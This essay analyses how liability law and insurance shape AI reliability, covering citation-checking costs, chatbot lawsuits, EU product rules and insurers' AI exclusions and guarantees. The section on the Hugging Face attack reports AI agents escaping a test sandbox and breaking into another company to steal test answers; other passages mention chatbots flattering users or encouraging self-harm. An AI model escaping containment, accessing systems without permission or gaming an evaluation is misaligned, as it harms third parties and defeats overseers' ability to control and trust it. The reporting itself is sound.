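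Checking citations can achieve this for much less money. Suppose a lawyer's usual tool fabricates 5% of citations, an average of one per 20-citation brief. Each fabrication that reaches the court has a 10% chance of costing the lawyer $5,000, for an expected cost of $500. A better tool fabricates 1% but costs an extra $200 per brief. Looking up all 20 citations costs $50 in staff time and catches 95% of the fabrications.

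| Choice | Added cost per brief | Fabrications filed per brief | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tool, no check | $0 | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| Better tool, no check | $200 | 0.2 | $100 | $300 |
| Usual tool with a check | $50 | 0.05 | $25 | $75 |
| Better tool with a check | $250 | 0.01 | $5 | $255 |

A lawyer who couldn't check citations would buy the better tool. For a lawyer who already checks them, the better tool saves only another $20 in penalties, so it isn't worth $200. This applies the stopping rule for buying accuracy to two competing precautions. Checking reduces the fabrications that reach the court by 95%, but the model still produces fake cases as often as before.

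The example leaves out the time needed to replace a fabricated case with a real one. If each replacement took more than about $240 of the lawyer's time, the better tool would be worth buying even if the lawyer still checked every citation. Sanctions could then improve AI models indirectly, because lawyers who have to check their citations find out how much time they lose to a bad tool. They would pay for a better one to save that time, and lawyers with many briefs to write would be willing to pay the most.

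Programs can do some of the checking, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, using Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contained errors. In an ordinary brief with fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, and a person would have to check each one.

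The agents were best at catching the errors that courts punish most visibly. Nearly all of them found more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They did much worse on wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers. They also sometimes mistook real cases for fakes because CourtListener didn't include them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend wider free access to court decisions, which would especially help people without lawyers. In Canada, a free national database already covers most recent judgments, and one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

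Checking citations may take more work as models change. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. If AI also makes documents cheaper to write, people will probably file more of them, and courts could have more citations to check even if the fabrication rate falls.

A lawyer has to read a real case, not just look it up, to know whether it supports the argument. At 15 minutes a case and $300 an hour, reading 20 cases would cost $1,500, thirty times as much as the lookup in the example. A model that described cases reliably could be worth much more to lawyers than one that merely stopped inventing them, if courts let them read less. The American Bar Association's guidance leaves some room for this, saying that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Courts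 have been less flexible. In October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court was reviewing filings by someone who had admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

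## Do product liability claims reach AI developers?

Courts fine the people who file fabricated citations. A developer pays damages for its system's mistakes only if someone sues it and wins or obtains a settlement. Most of the prominent American suits concern deaths and serious injuries. Many rely on product liability because it can make a company pay without proof that it was careless. The plaintiffs must first overcome several defences that have little to do with how often the system is wrong.

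### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts developed product liability for physical goods, and they have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopaedia to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot's medical advice is text, like the encyclopaedia, but people may follow it as directly as a pilot follows a chart.

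The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed the design-defect claim to continue.

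Lawyers differ on how broadly they describe the ruling. Morrison Foerster's title suggests a general change in the status of software, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) emphasises that Conway rejected a categorical argument against applying product liability. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* gives a narrower account, which the opinion supports. Conway wrote that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

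Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes two of the precedents that the judge in *Garcia* discussed. A Florida court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a claim about a defect in the app. A Connecticut court refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat as a product when a mother blamed its violent content for a stabbing. A claim about a missing age check resembles the Lyft case, but a claim about a wrong medical answer could resemble either. *Garcia* therefore gives developers a clearer reason to add safeguards around a model than to reduce its error rate.

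The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also worries about Conway's decision that Google could be liable as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that every developer that lets other companies build on its model could become strictly liable for their products. That would discourage developers from sharing their models, but it would also put the cost of an error on the company best placed to fix it for every deployer at once.

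The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before a jury or appeals court could test the ruling. They kept most of the terms private, so other developers know such a claim can survive but not how much it is worth. Other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling, and they have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in the lawsuits against it, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

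The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by applying product liability to AI systems nationwide. To win a design claim, a plaintiff would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, much as in a negligence case. A separate claim would cover systems in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

### Contract terms and financial losses

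Even when something is clearly a product, a buyer who has only lost money usually has to rely on the contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that companies that had chartered ships couldn't bring product liability claims against the maker of turbines that had damaged only themselves, because warranties already deal with products that don't work as promised. By the same reasoning, someone who overpays tax because of a chatbot's mistake will probably have to rely on the terms of use.

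Those terms offer very little. In its American terms of December 2024, OpenAI warned users not to treat answers as their only source of truth and capped damages at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 for an answer that caused a $50,000 loss. If 1% of errors led to a claim, the damages would add no more than $2.40 to the expected cost of an error, compared with $500 in the earlier invented example, where the legal loss was $50,000.

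Terms of use can also keep a dispute out of court. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. In 2024 a federal judge sent the case to arbitration, which is private and sets no precedent for courts.

Disclaimers give developers less protection when somebody is hurt. Courts generally don't let sellers of consumer products disclaim strict liability for physical injuries, and a contract can't bind someone who never agreed to it. Suits over medical advice are therefore among the best tests of whether liability reaches ordinary inaccuracy. In one, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing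 the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The rule about financial loss doesn't apply to either suit, but OpenAI can still argue that advice is information and not a product.

Consumer protection law can avoid both problems. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports a parallel claim that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A deception claim doesn't require a court to call ChatGPT a product, but it targets the gap between a company's promises and its performance, which OpenAI could close by making ChatGPT more accurate or by promising less.

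### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. Conway accepted that users have a right to receive speech but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman says any suggestion that the output wasn't speech is clearly wrong. The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief urging higher courts to review the question immediately, but Conway refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, and the settlement later ended the case.

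Winning this argument wouldn't fully protect developers. Defamation is speech, but courts still award damages for it when the speaker was at fault. If judges treat AI answers the same way, plaintiffs may have to prove carelessness, which product liability would not require. Free-speech law might also limit what courts can demand of an app's design. Goldman argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the government can't compel one. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

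Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of somebody else's content. Social media companies have relied on it for years. The protection fits chatbots less well because it doesn't cover a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A developer might reply that a user's prompt and other people's writing shaped the answer. The defence may work better when a system quotes a website word for word than when it invents a crime or a drug dose. According to Law360, both this defence and the free-speech defence are at issue in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, which the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help.

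### Proving that a safer design existed

Many states require a plaintiff who claims a design defect to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer design. An engineer can point to a missing guard on a power mower, but a language model has no line of code that produces a particular bad answer. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that when a model makes a choice "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why".

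Plaintiffs can show that an extra safeguard works without understanding the whole model. They can propose age checks, a rule that ends dangerous conversations or an alert to a human reviewer, and test each one. It is harder to prove that the safeguard would have prevented a particular injury. Plaintiffs normally have to show that it more likely than not would have. If a new version of a model gives 40% fewer dangerous answers, and nothing else is known about the case, there is only a 40% chance that it would have prevented the answer in question, so the plaintiff could lose even though the improvement would have spared hundreds of people.

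California makes this easier. In the lumber-loader case, *Barker*, the state's Supreme Court decided that once a plaintiff shows a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer can't meet that burden simply by saying nobody understands its model. But the plaintiff still has to connect the design to the injury, which is difficult when a death has several possible causes.

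### The coordinated California cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. In November OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said Raine had misused the service and broken its terms, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

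More families sued later that year. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together lawsuits from several counties as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. National Law Review counts twelve cases. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o, a model many users found unusually flattering.

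The coordination order lets one court manage the early stages of similar cases. It doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused any of the deaths. In October 2026, the Tech Justice group and its partners filed four more suits, which they expected to become part of the coordinated proceeding. They had already brought a dozen against OpenAI.

Coordination could matter even before a trial. Each family can use the same internal documents and expert evidence, so proving that a safer design was possible costs less per case. OpenAI can also see the claims together and estimate what a verdict in one might cost it in the others. But the alleged failures mostly concern how a model behaves over long conversations with vulnerable people, so a verdict for the families might push OpenAI to prevent those failures without giving it much reason to fix a wrong date or a misquoted judgment.

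### False statements about real people

Defamation suits test ordinary accuracy more directly. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised that this was false and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* decided that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's statement about Walters as fact, citing ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes and the journalist's doubts. Walters also had no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done, and had suffered no measurable loss. The judge added that blaming OpenAI merely for releasing a model that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability. Under the judge's reasoning about warnings, a developer can reduce its liability by telling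 users that its model's errors are common.

Wolf River Electric, the solar company that sued Google over its AI summaries, has a stronger claim because it says customers cancelled contracts. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias. The settlement shows that a false statement can have consequences for a developer, but hiring an adviser on bias won't necessarily make Meta's model more accurate about other people.

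Some developers' responses have been narrower still. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT would break off a reply instead of producing certain names. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Blocking a name is an easy way to prevent a second lawsuit from the same person, but it does not protect people who have not yet complained.

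Businesses that use chatbots can face simpler claims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$800 because its website chatbot had misled him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because he was a customer relying on the airline's own information. Whoever supplied the chatbot wasn't a party to the case.

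### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure how well an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how the model escaped its isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

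A subscription's cap on damages would not obviously protect OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, which was not harmed as a customer. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He instead asked for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The computing power would be worth about 0.012% of OpenAI's value, which Florida's attorney general has put at about $850 billion.

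Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It asked a California court to bar OpenAI from accessing computers without permission, including through its agents. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It seeks no damages, and says it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that Hugging Face isn't a party and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

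LASST relies partly on AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, and LASST has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. In a separate case about the federal hacking law, the Ninth Circuit decided that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt points out that courts must still work out which person.

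The eight states that sued in October also cite the attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents. Legal action did follow the attack, but it came from a nonprofit and state governments. OpenAI says it had taken "a series of actions" in response to the attack before LASST sued, so the suit can't have caused those changes.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU has answered some of these questions by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

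The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. These rules help claimants when nobody can fully explain how a model works. However, companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

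But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used solely for work. It leaves purely financial loss to national law. Only individuals can claim for their own losses.

| Harm | American law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer leads to a physical injury | Negligence, or product liability if the court treats the answer as more than information | Covered if the software is defective |
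| A wrong answer costs a user money | Usually contract, with damages often capped by the terms of use | Not covered |
| A false answer damages a stranger's reputation | Defamation | Not covered |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's computers | Hacking law or negligence | Not covered |

Even for injuries, software is still treated differently from its content. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the earlier directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's highest court decided that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper column. An injured user could reply that the software's purpose is to produce answers, so a dangerous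 answer is a malfunction.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some that the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of harms that the product rules leave out still depend on each country's law.

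### What companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. Such features take more than a few hours to design and test, so the company had presumably started work earlier, perhaps because it expected the suit or the publicity. A year later it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a decision it attributed to news reports and questions from regulators.

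OpenAI also moved quickly. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The following month it introduced parental controls and started work on estimating users' ages. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, which cut failures by about three-fifths. This is a real gain in reliability, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and they covered one narrow kind of failure.

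Developers faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by chatbots, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. In October California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and allows people injured by violations to sue. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers after Reuters published the company's internal guidelines, which suggests that bad publicity can produce similar changes without a verdict or even a suit like Garcia's.

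The lawsuits probably still mattered. They created much of the publicity and gave legislators detailed examples, and the companies added the safeguards that the plaintiffs said were missing. But those safeguards were easy to announce and didn't require a more accurate model. I expect liability to have its clearest effect on failures that are shocking and easy to trace.

### Can the consumer-expectations test demand more than consumers do?

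The Raines allege that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Holding developers to this test could make AI more reliable than consumer demand does, because people pay for the safety they can observe and may expect much more than they are getting.

Suppose users believe a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, when the true figure is once in 10,000. They won't pay extra for a safer chatbot, because they think theirs is already that safe. A court that judges the chatbot by users' expectations could still find it defective, which would give the developer a reason to make it safer. If users believed the figure was once in 1,000, that standard would give the developer no reason to improve the chatbot, even if a cheap fix were available.

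The test therefore works best against failures that users don't know about. Somebody who expects a chatbot to get dates wrong may not expect it to encourage self-harm. But each publicised failure or on-screen warning makes the next failure less surprising. Advertising that promises reliability makes failures more surprising, so the company may have to meet the standard it advertised.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court also limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Jurors may have a firm view about a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, but not about how many drug interactions it can misread and still be safe enough. To judge the drug errors, they would probably have to use the risk-benefit test, under which a developer can be liable for omitting an improvement that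 no user expected.

The same court decided in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because bystanders have no chance to choose a safer product. Under the EU directive, a product must provide the safety a person is "entitled to expect", rather than the safety users have come to tolerate, so a court could find a familiar kind of error unacceptable even after years of warnings.

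## Do insurers reward lower error rates or exclude AI?

Few AI injury claims have reached a verdict, so insurers have little evidence of what an AI error will cost in court. Many have responded by seeking permission to exclude AI from their standard policies. A smaller group sells cover for AI errors. One of them, the German reinsurer Munich Re, sets its price partly by measuring how well a model performs.

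### The exclusions

Most American general liability policies build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO issued three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to their policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the coverage each one removes.

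| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it removes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. Under CG 40 48, an insurer could still have to pay if a shop's chatbot gave advice that injured a customer, but not if the chatbot defamed a stranger.

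The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the new exclusions reach. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes a run of defective products, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. An insurer might argue that each "pass" is a response, even though the camera doesn't write anything.

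These forms have little effect on cover for the most ordinary AI errors, such as a wrong tax answer that costs a client money, because those fall under professional liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and other policies, which removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's material came from AI, so a firm that relied on a consultant's report could lose its cover if it didn't notice that the consultant had used a chatbot to produce it.

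None of this wording depends on the error rate, so a firm whose AI system is wrong once in a million answers loses cover on the same terms as one whose system is wrong once in ten. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some exclusions for architects and engineers cite error rates, but the figures come from research on legal and general-purpose AI. An engineer with a much more accurate tool would presumably still lose cover.

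### How many policies exclude AI?

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses. CSIS, which summarizes the report, says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the companies seeking them.

The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies, and an insurer with approval may never use its exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but says its extent may not be clear until companies renew their policies. She also thinks some insurers will hesitate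 because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

A founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. Testudo's product becomes more attractive if they do. Firmer evidence comes from surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks under lighter state regulation. Big I reports that some of them had added AI exclusions to their policies before ISO's forms took effect, but nobody seems to have published the share of policies that contain them.

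CSIS also illustrates the insurers' retreat with a table, but the table can't show a retreat in 2026 because it adapts work that the insurance broker Aon did in 2023, before the ISO forms existed. It pairs AI losses with types of policy and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. Many of these exclusions have little to do with AI. Employment liability insurance, for example, doesn't normally pay for damaged property, whatever caused the damage.

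Unless the insurer has added an exclusion, an older policy may still pay for an AI error because its wording doesn't mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". CSIS cites an estimate from an AIUC-led report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and unpriced. Such cover can't reward accuracy, because the insurer charges the same however accurate the customer's AI is, and even if the customer uses none. It may be shrinking further, since ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

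### What specialist policies pay for

Munich Re launched its AI insurance, aiSure, in 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham 2022) reports that it found few buyers at first, and that business picked up as machine learning became common. Its main competitors are newer. Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, AIUC launched publicly that July, and Testudo started in January 2026.

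| Seller | What leads to a payment | What the seller checks first | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The model makes an error, or its error rate passes an agreed threshold | Past predictions against real outcomes, and how the developer monitors the model | €15 million through a partner, Mosaic |
| Armilla | A claim over wrong outputs, poor performance or an AI agent's actions, where no cyberattack occurred | The software's performance, in at least one case | $25 million |
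| Testudo | A legal claim over AI errors, defamation, copyright, injury, damage or leaked data | No "invasive" audit | $9.25 million |
| AIUC | A claim over an AI agent's failure | Certification under its own standard, AIUC-1 | $50 million |

The Mosaic limit comes from The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, and Armilla's comes from Armilla (2026). Testudo's comes only from AgentInsured, an anonymous market guide, so it is less certain. CSIS says the specialist market offers at most $25–50 million in coverage per customer.

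Some established insurers have also added AI cover to their ordinary products. CSIS reports that CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and that Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. Testudo instead insures companies that use other people's AI systems and turns away developers, including those that customise an existing model.

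Munich Re links price to accuracy most clearly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a model's quality and the stability of its performance "determine the premium", but gives no rates. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC don't appear to publish any discount for a lower error rate.

The companies that test AI systems don't always pay the claims. Leung and colleagues identify Armilla, Testudo and AIUC as managing general agents, which design and sell policies backed by other insurers' money. An agent will eventually lose that backing if its customers make too many claims, but until then it earns nothing from a customer it rejects, so it has less reason than Munich Re to test strictly.

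Leung and colleagues also compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 things that can go wrong with AI. They found that AIUC advertises cover for 44 of the 55, Armilla for 30, Testudo for 22 and aiSure for 12. The aiSure policy has the most precise measure of accuracy but covers far fewer kinds of failure than the other three. The contracts may cover less than the insurers advertise.

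Leung and colleagues found more claims of cover than exclusions across the 26 products they compared. Their count doesn't measure whether a typical business is more likely to have cover or an exclusion, because they included 14 of the products for covering AI and gave a small specialist policy the same weight as wording that any American insurer can adopt. The law firm Fenwick says insurers have more often responded to AI with exclusions.

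### How a performance guarantee rewards accuracy

AiSure often backs an AI vendor's promise to its customer. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will wrongly decide no more than 2% of a retailer's refund requests. Over 100,000 decisions, that allows 2,000 errors. If the model gets 3% wrong, it makes 3,000 errors, 1,000 over the limit. At an agreed $200 for each excess error, the vendor owes the retailer $200,000, which the insurer pays.

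The retailer doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, and it can recover a purely financial loss, which negligence law often wouldn't compensate. Munich Re's slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe this as insuring "errors above expectation".

Bad luck alone would cost the insurer little. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the number of errors would usually be between 1,910 and 2,090, and the insurer's average payment would be about $3,500. The larger danger is that the model becomes less accurate after the insurer has tested it, perhaps because customers start making different kinds of requests. The next table leaves out luck and shows what the 2% guarantee would cost if the error rate might rise by one percentage point.

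| Error rate when tested | Chance of the rise | Excess errors if it happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| 2% | 5% | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1.5% | 20% | 500 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 | $0 |

If the premium follows the expected payment, the vendor in the first row could save $30,000 by monitoring its model well enough to reach the second row, or $20,000 by reducing its tested error rate to 1.5%. Because no judge or jury is involved, the insurer can reward either improvement without estimating how many customers will sue.

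The reward stops once the model is safely below the threshold. In this example, improving from 1% to 0.5% saves nothing, and the guarantee never pays for the first 2,000 errors, which could cost the retailer $400,000. Michael Berger, who works on AI insurance at Munich Re, says in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024) that the company also sells cover that pays from the first error. With that cover, a model with a 2% error rate would lead to $400,000 in expected payments at $200 per error, and halving the rate would cut them by $200,000.

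Vendors also choose what error rate to guarantee. In *AI makes mistakes?*, Lucas reports that Munich Re's Michael von Gablenz said the insurer was comfortable covering error rates "from very low to high", with the difference reflected in the premium. A vendor with a poor model can therefore guarantee a 10% error rate instead of 2%, and only its customers can press it to promise a lower one. A performance guarantee is good evidence that business customers will pay for reliability, but it does little to show that liability makes anyone buy more of it than customers want.

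The choice of measure matters too. The Royal Gazette gives the example of a fraud detector guaranteed to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. A vendor could meet that guarantee by flagging every transaction, which would make the detector useless, so the contract would also have to limit false alarms.

Chatbots are harder to guarantee than fraud detectors because people can ask them almost anything, and many questions have no single right answer. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore proposes testing a generative model on one specified task, with limits on what users can ask and a clear definition of a false answer. This might suit a chatbot that only explains a bank's fees, but it would be much less suitable for ChatGPT as a whole.

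When a vendor builds on another company's model, the developer may change that model without warning. Munich Re suggests it could respond by pausing the cover, changing the guaranteed threshold or adjusting the price. A pause gives the vendor an urgent reason to fix its product, but the vendor or its customer must pay for errors in the meantime.

### When insurers check procedures instead

It costs an insurer less to ask how a company manages its AI than to test the AI. Suppose the deployer in the earlier invented example pays a flat premium of $50,000, and its insurer offers 10% off to companies with a written AI policy. Writing the policy costs the deployer $2,000 and saves it $5,000. Halving the error rate costs $20,000 and earns no discount, so the deployer will write the policy without reducing its error rate.

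Insurers already encourage this kind of preparation. In a guide for risk managers, Chubb advises companies to document their AI governance before renewing their insurance and to check their AI vendors more carefully. Checking vendors could lead a company to a more accurate system, but documentation helps only if somebody acts on it.

Still, good procedures can prevent errors, as one of Munich Re's claims suggests. Berger described a client whose monitoring didn't detect a change in its data quickly enough. The client took months to restore its model's performance, and wrong automated decisions cost it money throughout. An insurer that asked how often the client checked its model might have spotted the weakness. Asking about a specific check is more useful than asking whether the company has a policy.

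AIUC-1 combines procedures with testing. Its 51 requirements cover areas such as security, safety, reliability and privacy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, certification involves quarterly red-teaming and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its product went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before the company obtained insurance through AIUC.

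This testing is far more thorough than a questionnaire, but most of the tests simulate attacks or known failures. They don't sample the questions that ordinary callers ask, so they can't measure the error rate in normal use. The number of tests is also hard to interpret without the number the product failed. And if every certified company paid the same premium, a company that barely passed couldn't lower its premium by improving further.

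Testudo's promise to avoid invasive audits makes its insurance easier to buy. Testudo tracks AI lawsuits and reports on companies' exposure to them, which may help it predict which industries will face claims. But two companies in the same industry could have very different error rates, and Testudo would struggle to tell which one makes fewer errors without testing their systems.

### Is an AI error insurable?

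Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. Three problems stood out: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know more about their risk than insurers do. The table summarises the Geneva Association's concerns and applies the same criteria to the refund guarantee.

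| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | The refund guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic testing, insurers can't tell whether failures are random | Testing shows how the error rate varies |
| Maximum possible loss (fails) | One failure could cause enormous losses | $19.6 million if every decision is wrong |
| Average loss (fails) | Misinformation and fines can be very expensive | $200 for each excess error |
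| Loss frequency | Insurers have little past data | Thousands of past decisions provide it |
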